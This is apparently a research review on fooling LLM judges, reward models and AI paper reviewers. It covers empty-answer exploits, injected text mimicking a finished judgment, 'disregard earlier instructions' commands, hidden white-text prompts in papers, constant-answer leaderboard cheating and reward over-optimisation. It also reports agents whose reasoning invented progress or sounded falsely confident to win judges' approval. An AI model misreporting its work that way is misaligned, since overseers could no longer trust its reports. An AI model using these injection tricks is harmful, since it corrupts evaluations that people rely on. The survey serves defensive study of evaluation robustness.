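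In RobustJudge, Li and colleagues found that hand-written attacks beat optimised ones, while Shi and colleagues found the reverse with JudgeDeceiver. This is probably because JudgeDeceiver optimised its text for the judge under attack, whereas several of the optimised attacks in RobustJudge were optimised on another model and then transferred. Li and colleagues also didn't run JudgeDeceiver's search and instead used a fixed template adapted from it.

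Ordinary language can also mislead judges that compare answers. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that adding persuasive wording to incorrect maths solutions raised their scores by up to 8% on average, and that pairwise judges were susceptible too.

### Judges that accept empty answers

An empty answer can fool a judge even when the judge has a reference solution in its prompt and only has to check whether two answers match. Zhao and colleagues noticed this when a training run collapsed. The policy had learned to reply with only a stock opening phrase, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked about 90% of these replies correct. The table shows how often several judges accepted the ten empty answers described earlier, across five sets of questions.

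| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Retrained 32B judge | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Retrained 7B judge | 0.1% | 2.9% |

In the paper's results, GPT-4o's false positive rate reached 53.6% with an opening phrase, 35% with a blank answer and 24.4% with punctuation. The paper states that punctuation alone can produce a rate of up to 35%, but that figure comes from the blank answer.

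These averages combine rates that differ widely between types of question. Claude 4 accepted 0.7% of the empty answers on the mixture of school and university subjects reported earlier, but 28.2% on competition mathematics. o1 accepted 0.4% on competition mathematics and 17.6% on school arithmetic. A developer who tested the two judges on only one of these sets could easily choose the wrong judge for another set.

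To build the retrained judges, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 questions. They kept only the first sentence of each, which usually introduces a method without applying it, and labelled them all incorrect. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on these sentences and 160,000 ordinary judging examples. None of the ten test answers appeared among the new examples, and the 7B judge's agreement with human verdicts stayed high.

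The ordinary judging examples probably account for most of the improvement. An existing judge, fine-tuned from the same 7B model on the 160,000 examples alone, accepted 1.1% of the empty answers on average, compared with 12.6% for the original model. It also used a different prompt, which may explain part of that drop. The extra sentences made more difference in the worst case, where they reduced the rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

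A fixed list of ten answers is also an easy test. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) finds new answers by sampling short, natural-looking tokens from the judge's own next-token predictions. Across six Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges, the false positive rate exceeded 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. These "ensemble" rates presumably pool the results of many tokens, so they are not comparable with the averages above.

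According to *AdvJudge-Zero*, such judges are easy to fool because a one-word verdict depends on a single number:

gap = (w_yes − w_no) · h

Here h is the judge's internal state just before it answers, and w_yes and w_no are the weights for the words "yes" and "no". The judge outputs "yes" if the gap is positive. This step is much like the last step in a reward model. To change the answer, an attacker only has to move h far enough in one direction.

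### Reasoning before the verdict

Reasoning first might help if judges are vulnerable because they give a verdict immediately. Zhao and colleagues told judges to reason step by step, sampled five replies to each question and took the majority verdict. In a separate test, they removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the submitted answer and the reference solution. The table shows the average share of empty answers that two of the judges accepted.

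| Questions | 72B, immediate | 72B, reasoning and voting | 72B, no question | 7B, immediate | 7B, reasoning and voting | 7B, no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed subjects | 51.4% | 5.3% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 34.6% | 0.2% |
| Open-ended reasoning | 62.3% | 34.5% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 23.9% | 2.3% |
| School arithmetic | 87.6% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 87.6% | 0.7% |
| High-school mathematics | 78.7% | 81.0% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 51.6% | 6.1% |
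| Competition mathematics | 54.0% | 38.1% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.0% |

Reasoning and voting almost cured the larger judge on mixed subjects, yet made it slightly worse on school arithmetic. They made the smaller judge worse on every set. The experiment changed two things at once, but voting can't have done most of the damage. If each reply is wrong with probability p, and the replies are independent, the majority of five is wrong with probability

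10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

Voting lowers an error rate of 30% to 16% and raises one of 70% to 84%. It never raises the rate by more than about a fifth, so it could not alone have taken the smaller judge's rate from 12.8% to 87.6%.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that capable judges solve the question themselves and then compare their own answer, instead of the submitted one, with the reference. This would explain why removing the question worked so well in mathematics, and why the 32B and 72B Qwen judges accepted more empty answers than the 7B and 14B ones. It also fits the results for reasoning. A judge that reasons first can solve nearly all school arithmetic problems, find that its own answer matches the reference and accept the empty one. It solves fewer competition problems and accepts fewer empty answers to them.

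The explanation is incomplete, because the larger judge still accepted half the empty answers to open-ended questions when it wasn't given the question. Removing the question is also impractical when a judge needs it to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

Models trained to reason don't have a clear advantage either. Li and colleagues ran seven attacks on ten judges that used absolute scoring. The attacks succeeded 82.8% of the time against GPT-5 and 92.1% against gpt-oss-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, compared with 71.3% against the older GPT-4o. Very small effects count as successes, so the average effect size is more informative. As a fraction of the full grading range, it was 0.12 for GPT-5 and 0.26 for gpt-oss-120B, and GPT-4o had the lowest average of all ten judges. One attack that tells the judge to disregard its earlier instructions had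 an average effect of 0.86 on gpt-oss-120B.

The newest of these judges date from 2025, and they differ in much more than reasoning. A fairer test would run the same attacks on one model with its reasoning switched on and off.

### Changing the instructions

Removing the question shows how much a prompt can matter. Li and colleagues tested the effect of prompts more broadly, using translations and three widely used templates. The shortest, Vanilla, only asks for the better answer. Google Vertex adds criteria and asks for an explanation, and Arena-Hard also tells the judge to write its own answer first. The table gives success rates for two injection attacks. The first number in each cell is for text made to look as if the judge has already finished its task, and the second is for text that imitates a judge's reasoning.

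| Judge | Vanilla | Google Vertex | Arena-Hard | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 12.9%, 10.0% | 7.1%, 1.7% | 3.3%, 0.0% | 14.2%, 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0%, 15.8% | 27.5%, 0.0% | 39.2%, 0.8% | 2.5%, 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.5%, 40.8% | 49.2%, 33.3% | 96.3%, 1.7% | 14.2%, 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7%, 25.0% | 73.3%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.8% | 1.7%, 0.0% |

No existing template was safest for every judge. Against the pretended completion, Arena-Hard was the safest of the three templates for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. The safest template depended just as much on the attack. Switching Mistral from Vanilla to Arena-Hard raised the success rate of the pretended completion by 59 percentage points but lowered that of another attack by 39.

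Imitated reasoning almost never worked when the prompt asked the judge for an explanation, except on Mistral with the Google Vertex template. Perhaps the imitation works only on a judge that would otherwise answer at once, because having to write an explanation makes the judge rely more on the actual translations. This is a guess, since the templates also differ in other ways.

To write the optimised template, the researchers split prompts into six components, including the judge's role, the criteria and the required explanation. They varied one component at a time, kept the version that made the first attack least successful, and repeated the cycle three times. They used OpenChat and Chinese-to-English translations for this search, then tested the template more widely.

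The paper's table contradicts its claim that the new template consistently outperforms the existing ones. On the judge used in the search, the attack used in the search succeeds 14.2% of the time with the new template, which is more often than with any of the three ordinary templates. The new template's advantage is that it avoids the severe failures that the others have on particular judges.

The type of text being judged also affected the results. Averaged over three attacks and four judges, comparisons failed most often for summaries of code (74.0%) and of news articles (69.6%). They failed 35.3% of the time for translations and about 30% for logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest that correctness is a clearer standard than fluency or completeness and so leaves less room for manipulation. But the judge sometimes mattered more than the subject. The failure rate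 for mathematics ranged from 6.8% with Qwen2.5-7B to 60.0% with Mistral-7B.

Even true background information in a prompt can distort a judge's verdict. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues kept 1,520 responses unchanged and told the judge how its verdicts would affect the evaluated model's future. This systematically changed the judge's assessments.

### Reading the author's reasoning

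Judges increasingly evaluate agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, and often read an agent's reasoning as well as a record of its actions. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested whether that reasoning can persuade the judge even when the actions have failed. In a first trial, two agents built on GPT-5-mini attempted 50 web tasks. One was told to report problems faithfully, and the other to sound confident and treat problems as minor.

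The two agents completed almost the same share of tasks, but the judges overstated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 percentage points with GLM-4.1V as the judge and 22.9 with GPT-4o. The instructions could also have changed what the agent did, so the researchers ran a stricter test. They rewrote the reasoning in 800 records of agents at work and left every action and screenshot unchanged.

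Rewritten reasoning misled the judges most when it claimed steps that had never happened. GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V then accepted 20 to 30 percentage points more of the failed attempts, compared with 5 to 10 points more when the rewrite only made the style more confident. The judges often accepted the invented claims even though they had screenshots that contradicted them.

Stronger judges were harder to fool, but even a small increase in their false positive rate can be large relative to the original rate. Blaming imaginary faults in the website raised Claude Sonnet 4's rate by 7.8 points, a relative increase of 50%, which implies a rise from about 16% to 23%. For o4-mini, a 7.5-point increase amounted to 117%, or a rise from about 6% to 14%. Both o4-mini and GLM-4.1V reason before they answer, yet GLM-4.1V was among the easiest judges to fool. The researchers attribute the better results of o4-mini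 and GPT-5-mini to their ability to check claims against the screenshots.

Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning helped some models more than others. The extra errors caused by invented progress fell from 7.5 points to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, from 27 to 18 for GPT-4o, and only from 36 to 32 for Pixtral-12B. More sceptical judges also tended to reject more attempts that had succeeded. *Can You Trick the Grader?* likewise found that countermeasures in the prompt did not remove the effect of persuasive wording.

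### Arguing with the judge

A judge can also reach the right verdict and then abandon it. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) kept pairs of answers from two chatbot benchmarks fixed and varied only the conversation after the judge's decision. A judge is stable if it repeats its verdict when asked again or neutrally invited to reconsider, and robust if it keeps the verdict under targeted pressure. In the experiments, stable judges were not necessarily robust.

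A judge's consistency across repeated runs is therefore weak evidence of whether an attacker could argue it into changing its verdict. The attacker must be able to reply to the judge, as when an automated grader accepts appeals. An author who submits a text once and receives a score can't do this.

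## Can someone without access to the scorer succeed?

Someone who has never seen a scorer's weights or scores can still fool it, often with a plain instruction that many language models will follow. The success rate varies greatly between models. There is less evidence about deployed scorers, because people have found attempts to manipulate them but can rarely tell whether the attempts worked.

### Four levels of access

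| What the attacker has | What the attacker can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer's weights | Compute gradients and read internal states | Gradient-guided token swaps |
| Scores on request | Try many texts and keep the best, or train a policy on the scores | TOMPA |
| A similar model to practise on | Find an attack on the practice model and hope that it transfers | Phrases found on FlanT5-xl |
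| Nothing | Reuse a known trick or write an instruction by hand | Empty answers |

An attacker can also use any method listed below their level. Developers publish the weights of many reward models, but having them gave no clear advantage in the earlier attacks on Skywork's model. An attacker who has only the scores may need a lot of them. One pass through the prompts Zhang and colleagues used to train TOMPA takes 80,000 scores. The operator of a private scorer could charge for those queries or notice them.

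Knowing the wording of a judge's prompt, the test questions and the rival answers also helps, but an attacker can fool a weak scorer without any of this. Anyone could type the ten empty answers that Zhao and colleagues tested. One model built specially to check answers accepted a blank space 66.8% of the time on a set of maths problems, according to TechTalks' *LLM-as-a-judge easily fooled by a single token, study finds* (2025).

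### Practising on a different model

Raina and colleagues designed their attack for someone who cannot see the judge and cannot query it often without running up costs or attracting suspicion. They found their phrases using FlanT5-xl and added them unchanged to texts that Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 then graded. All of these models are now outdated. On conversational replies, the phrases raised the scores from nearly every model, and every model was very vulnerable when grading continuity. The phrases worked less well when the more powerful models graded overall quality, and results on summaries were mixed. Raina and colleagues write in their introduction that the phrases make the other judges return the maximum score whatever the text, but this is true only in the best cases.

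Attacks on reward models have transferred less well. Bukharin and colleagues found weak transfer of Adv-RM's attacks involving Skywork-Gemma 27B, and none between Llama-Nemotron 70B and Nemotron-4 340B. The method explains part of this, because the attack on Nemotron-4 rewarded text that Llama-Nemotron scored low. Only the attack on Llama-Nemotron fairly tests transfer between the two, and even that test is doubtful if its second scorer, an in-house model, resembles Nemotron-4.

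More recent attacks on other kinds of model have transferred widely. *JevAdvBench* (2026) attacked Jev, a model trained to make decisions and report how confident it is in them, then sent the altered inputs it found to eight open models with no further search. These inputs reversed between 34.0% and 51.7% of the open models' correct decisions. For every model, at least one method of attack worked on 78.9% or more of the eligible questions. Reversing a decision may be easier than pushing a score in a chosen direction, so scorers could be less vulnerable than these figures suggest.

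Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, directly tested whether attacks transfer between LLM judges. They hid instructions in 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, and asked language models to review the papers and rate them out of ten. An attacking model read each review and rewrote the instruction for up to three rounds, stopping early if the rating reached ten. They then tried the best instruction for each reviewing model on the other models. The table shows the average rise in rating.

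| Instruction tuned on | Gemini 2.5 Pro as reviewer | DeepSeek as reviewer | GPT-5 as reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.97 | +2.78 | +1.04 |
| DeepSeek | +1.79 | +2.94 | +0.15 |
| GPT-5 | +2.09 | +2.72 | +2.23 |

(The paper prints +2.19 for GPT-5's instruction on Gemini, but the two averages it gives, 9.12 and 7.03, differ by 2.09.)

Gemini's and GPT-5's instructions can be compared fairly only on DeepSeek, which neither model had practised on. They did about equally well there, even though GPT-5's were mostly overt commands that claimed authority over the reviewer, while Gemini's often asked the reviewer to play a role. The table therefore doesn't support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that Gemini's instructions transferred most broadly because they avoided obvious commands.

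The instructions optimized against DeepSeek did worst on both of the other reviewers, possibly because the search for them was so short. The starting instruction already earned an average score of 9.90 from DeepSeek, so the search usually stopped after about one round and had little chance to find anything that would work on a more resistant reviewer. GPT-5 resisted more, and the instructions optimized against it grew from 258 to 634 characters as the search continued.

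A public competition to hijack AI agents produced a similar pattern when its organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on 15 models. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while attacks that had beaten weak models worked mainly on other weak ones. These attacks targeted agents, not scorers, and 44 is a small sample. Still, both results suggest that an attacker who cannot reach the real scorer should develop attacks on a model that is hard to fool.

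### What might make an attack transfer

One common explanation is that models with similar training data, training methods or architectures make similar mistakes. A shared architecture isn't essential, because phrases found by attacking FlanT5-xl also fooled models with different architectures. A shared developer isn't sufficient, since both Nemotron models come from Nvidia. None of these studies varied only the underlying language model or only the training data, so the separate effect of each remains untested.

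An attack can also fit its practice model too closely. GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable to shorter phrases than to longer ones, and Raina and colleagues suggest that the extra words exploited peculiarities of FlanT5-xl. They did not test this, but one way would be to search for a phrase on several practice models at once.

How well an attack transfers probably also depends on its type. Developers train most language models to follow instructions, so an attack written as an instruction exploits something the models share, whereas a preference for text without punctuation may be specific to one reward model. In *JevAdvBench*, attacks that added misleading context or tried to take over the model's task transferred best, while changes to wording and structure had success rates below 13% on all eight models. But the attacks that transferred best were also the strongest against Jev, so the difference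 may reflect their strength more than their ability to transfer.

### A constant answer on the leaderboards

Benchmarks that use LLM judges publish their results, and a high rank is good publicity. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested three such benchmarks with a "null model", a program that gives the same irrelevant answer to every question. A 2023 version of GPT-4 was the judge in all three. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto compare each answer with one from a reference model, and MT-Bench grades answers out of ten.

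| Entry | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best verified model at the time | 57.5% | 82.6% | 8.96 |
| Constant answer, written by hand | 76.8% | 67.2% | 7.75 |
| Constant answer with an optimised prefix | 86.5% | 83.0% | 9.55 |

Answers containing self-praise or instructions to choose them won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The answer that worked imitated the layout of the judge's prompt. In it, the attackers told the judge to disregard the real answers and gave it a fake question followed by two empty answers. GPT-4 tended to pick the first because both were empty, and the attackers had labelled them so that this choice counted as a win for the attack. They also wrote the text to win when the real answers were swapped, so judging each pair in both orders would not have stopped the attack.

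To improve the answer, Zheng and colleagues added a prefix and changed its tokens at random, keeping the changes that reduced

loss = Σ −log P(judge picks the constant answer to question i)

For AlpacaEval, the sum covered ten questions from a public dataset, and the search took 384 steps. The attackers knew the judge's prompt and could query the judge, but they did not use the benchmark's own questions.

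The access an attacker needed depended on the judge. The hand-written answer relied on the public prompt and beat GPT-4's reference answers most of the time, but its win rate was only 2.9% with Llama 3 8B as the judge and 0.4% with Llama 3 70B. After a search of up to 8,192 steps using the judge's responses, those rates rose to 95.4% and 95.1%. Searching on the real test questions raised them only slightly more, to 99.8% and 99.4%. A prefix optimised on reworded versions of the prompt still had a win rate of 92.1% on the official one with Llama 3 8B as the judge, so the attacker didn't need the exact wording. Against the Llama judges, feedback from the judge therefore helped far more than knowing the questions or the exact prompt.

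AlpacaEval's length correction raised the constant answer's win rate, because the benchmark adjusts for judges' tendency to favour long answers and the constant answer was short. Without the correction, the hand-written version won 59.5% of comparisons and the optimised version won 76.9%. Zheng and colleagues recommend that leaderboards add detectors for this kind of text, but they don't report any leaderboard making changes in response. Their experiment doesn't show that any real entrant has cheated this way.

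### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

Some authors have tried to manipulate AI reviewers of their own work. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported hidden instructions in 17 preprints (papers posted online before peer review). Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* shows an example in white text on a white background. *Hidden AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Papers Only Positive Comments* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries and that most of the papers were in computer science. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) counted 18 such preprints that month, though the two counts probably overlap. Some instructions only demanded a positive review, while others listed strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

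Conferences responded by treating the instructions as misconduct. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, said this applies even though its reviewers were not allowed to use language models (quoted in Willison, 2025). It compared the practice to offering a bribe to a reviewer who is not allowed to accept it. ICLR adopted a similar policy for 2026. One author quoted in the Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) said that a major conference had rejected a paper over a hidden prompt, although the conference's rules did not explicitly forbid hidden prompts.

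These counts show only that authors tried, despite the headline of Crouse's article. A hidden instruction can get a paper accepted only if a reviewer gives the file to a language model, the software passes the hidden text to the model, and the model obeys it. The reviewer must then keep the inflated verdict, and the change must be large enough to affect the decision. Most controlled studies test only whether the model obeys the instruction.

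### Do the instructions raise scores?

In the largest recent comparison, *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models each review 898 papers from three conferences, with and without a hidden instruction. They hid the instruction with an altered font, which showed human readers a harmless notice while the underlying characters told the model to write a positive review. The table shows how many of the papers that a model rated below 8 out of 10 without the instruction rose to 8 or higher with it.

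| Reviewer | NeurIPS 2022 papers | ICLR 2023 papers | ICLR 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.1% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.4% | 69.4% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 44.1% | 46.2% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.0% | 8.1% | 7.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 0.4% |

The developer mattered more than the release date. Gemini 3 Flash came out four months after GPT-5-mini but was far easier to manipulate. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, almost never raised a paper's rating to 8, though it did raise the ratings of 7% to 13% of papers. The study does not report how often ratings fell, so some of these increases may be random variation. The finding that the instruction softened criticism has the same problem. GPT-5.4's reviews contained fewer negative remarks on about a third of papers, but random variation between two reviews could produce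 a similar share.

GPT-4o-mini's results also varied greatly by conference. ICLR used the same rating scale in 2023 and 2025, so the scale cannot explain the drop from 91.9% to 25.8%. Something about the papers may have caused it.

The most effective wording of the instruction depends on the model. Zhou and colleagues tested four instructions copied from real manuscripts. A bare command to ignore earlier instructions and write a positive review had almost no effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro (−0.11 points) or GPT-5 (+0.05). Telling GPT-5 that it should recommend acceptance raised its average by 0.82 points, but adding a command to ignore its earlier instructions reduced that gain to 0.20, possibly because GPT-5 recognised the command as an attack. That combination was the most effective instruction on DeepSeek (+2.80) and Gemini (+1.91). A long text that resembled genuine reviewing guidelines worked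 best on GPT-5 (+1.24).

Rewriting the instruction after each review raised DeepSeek's average to 10.00 and GPT-5's to 6.99, from 5.73 with no attack. But these figures use the highest rating from several rounds, so part of the rise may be ordinary variation between reviews.

Some studies found little effect because the models already gave favorable reviews. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, reports acceptance rates of up to 100% with simple instructions, but many models accepted more than 95% of papers without them. *Publish to Perish* (2025) found in a small test that a model gave two papers average ratings of 8.3 and 8 without any hidden text, leaving little room to raise them. A larger study, *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), found that an instruction raised the average rating of 1,441 papers by about 0.35 points, to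 7.21.

The reviewer's own request can also override the hidden instruction. When Lin explicitly asked a model for critical comments, the hidden text had no effect. The test was informal, but it suggests that an author who doesn't know how the reviewer will use the model can't rely on hidden text to work.

The software matters too, because the hidden text has to reach the model. Zhou and colleagues extracted the text from each file before sending it to the reviewer. A system that turns pages into images would miss white text on a white background. Some systems also cut long papers short. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) hid its text in the conclusion, but one review system often cut that section off, so the paper inserted the text directly into that system's input, which a real author could not have done.

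Studies disagree about whether it matters where the instruction is placed. Li, Xiong and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash raised its rating of 91.1% of low-rated ICLR 2023 papers when the instruction came at the end, considerably more than when it came earlier. Zhou and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's average scores stayed between 8.90 and 8.97 wherever they placed it. The two studies used different instructions and models, and an average near 9 leaves little room for one position to outperform another. Li, Xiong and colleagues also found that repeating the instruction did not reliably help.

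Authors may be able to raise an AI reviewer's score without hidden text. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes experiments in which rewriting a whole paper, without changing its scientific content, raised AI reviewers' ratings by an average of 1.21 points out of ten. In another study the gain was 0.45. Clearer writing can improve a paper, so not all of that gain comes from fooling the reviewer. But a rewritten paper has no hidden command for a conference to find.

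### Instructions that worked in real reviews

The best evidence that hidden text can influence real reviews comes from conference organisers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML 2026 hid instructions in every submitted paper to catch reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to. Each instruction told a model to include two phrases in its review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. The chance of picking any particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a review was very unlikely to contain both by coincidence.

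The organisers found 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers, and checked each one by hand. They rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers who had broken the rule. The organisers didn't know which models the reviewers would use, so their position was much like that of an author with no access to the scorer. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models had followed the instructions more than 80% of the time.

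This shows that hidden text can pass through a real reviewer's software and appear in the finished review, but not that it can raise a rating. A model might include two harmless phrases when instructed to, but refuse the much larger request to praise a weak paper. The 795 reviews also don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many reviewers used a model and escaped detection. The organisers expected to catch mainly people who pasted a model's output without editing it.

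An author's chance of success also depends on how many reviewers use a model. If 1% of reviews come from a model that reads the hidden text, a paper with four reviews has about a 4% chance of getting at least one such review. If the instruction adds two points to that review's score, the paper's average rises by half a point. The real share is probably higher than 1%, because ICML could catch only careless rule-breakers and allowed other reviewers to use language models for some purposes.

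Failed attempts rarely become known. An author whose hidden instruction had no effect has no reason to admit it, and the rejection looks like any other. Authors can also remove the text before posting a paper publicly, so the known cases may come mostly from careless authors. When a conference screens for hidden text and rejects the paper before review, nobody learns whether the attack would have worked. Successful attempts are also hard to recognise, because an inflated review can look like honest praise.

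Conference organisers have also planted hidden instructions in submitted papers as traps, which makes it harder to tell which instructions came from authors. *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that NeurIPS 2026 did this. One reviewer, Sören Auer, sometimes converted papers into Word documents, which made some of the hidden text visible. He initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had added the instruction, and changed his mind only after finding hidden text in a second paper.

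## When does ordinary optimisation turn into an attack?

Policy training and best-of-n selection can fool a scorer even when nobody intends to, whereas authors who hide instructions in a paper mean to deceive the reviewer. A little optimisation usually improves the answers, but past a certain point the score keeps rising while quality falls, and further optimisation has the same effect as a deliberate attack.

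### How selection finds errors

A score combines an answer's true quality with some error, so choosing the highest score favours both good answers and overrated ones. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with variances v_q and v_e, then for an answer with a given score

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × v_q / (v_q + v_e)

When the random error in the scores has the same variance as the true quality of the answers, an answer that scores 4 points above average is only 2 points better on average. This error makes optimisation less effective, but answers with higher scores are still better on average.

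Quality can fall when the scorer rates out-of-distribution text. A scorer that has learned to reward length, for example, may keep rewarding it after extra words stop helping. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton think such failures caused most of the declines they measured in 2022.

One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small scorer rated a sponge the best of ten answers and a tornado the best of 100. Going from sponge to tornado raised the small scorer's score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold model's score from 0.48 to −0.34. The small scorer's best of 30,000 answers was a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55. This was higher than its score for a sponge, the usual answer, so the gold model made errors too.

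Training a policy can make a preference model's error spread. In the group-based training described earlier, overrating a bad answer does little harm while its score stays below the group's average. If the error lifts the score above the average, training reinforces the answer instead of discouraging it, and later batches contain more like it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) assumes that reward hacking often comes from such reversals. Its training method, which guards against them, reduced reward hacking on two benchmarks. This result is consistent with the assumption but doesn't show that reversals are the main cause.

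### Measuring the distance from the starting policy

To study how much optimisation is too much, researchers need a measure of how far a policy has moved. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Take an answer from the new policy, work out how many times likelier it is under the new policy than under the old one, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of this over the new policy's answers:

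KL = average of log[π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x)]

The KL divergence between two policies is zero if they are identical. If a new policy only gives answers from the better half of the old policy's range, and makes each twice as likely, its KL divergence from the old policy is log 2, or about 0.69.

For best-of-n selection, the value follows from the ranking alone. Give each possible answer a rank u between 0 (the lowest score) and 1 (the highest). Selection multiplies an answer's probability by n·u^(n−1), and the average of log u among the winners is −1/n. This gives

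KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

With n = 16, the KL divergence is 2.773 − 0.9375, or about 1.84. Its square root, which researchers write as d, is 1.35. Best-of-n moves away from the starting policy very slowly as n increases, since even n = 60,000 gives a KL divergence of only 10 and a d of 3.16.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is an upper bound on the divergence, although many papers treat it as exact. If a model can give only two answers, each half the time, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the n samples are unlikely to include repeats, as with long answers.

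### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller scorers, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the small scorers and tracked the gold score. These models are now history, but later studies have copied the design. The gain in gold score, R, followed two curves:

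best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the scorer and the method. Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how strongly the scorer's errors reduce quality later.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25. Choosing from 16 answers then gives a gain of 1.35 × (1 − 0.25 × 1.35), or about 0.90. The peak is at d = 2, which takes about 148 answers and gives a gain of 1.00. The gain drops to 0.66 with 60,000 answers and falls to zero at about 24 million. With these numbers, nearly all the benefit comes from the first few dozen answers.

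The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less certain, and it cannot hold for very small changes because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve also fitted results from methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A quadratic in d fitted those results about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact shape of the curve.

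KL divergence is also a poor way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence for the same change in quality, perhaps because a policy can drift in ways that affect neither score. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal scores from the small scorer, the methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

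The advantage of larger scorers shows in the constants. For reinforcement learning, a was almost the same for every scorer size, while b shrank as the scorer grew. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), so a modest change in b can move the peak a lot. If a/b rises from 2 to 3, the peak moves from d = 2.7 to d = 7.4. The amount of training data had a less regular effect on a and b. Extra data helped only if it was new. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons were no better than one, while a single pass over 8,000 was much better. Zhang and colleagues cite this work as showing that over-optimisation gets worse with larger reward models and more data, but it found the opposite.

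Policy size made surprisingly little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started with better answers, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence and the gap between the two scores was almost the same. The researchers tested only these two sizes, and warned that their curves might not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate the scorer.

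### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, made the role of data more precise. In their mathematical model, the qualities of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They proved that, with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K,

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

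Here p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The limit exists because M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and in this model they provide no information about any others. The gain therefore cannot exceed that of the best answer in the data that suits the prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise this limit.

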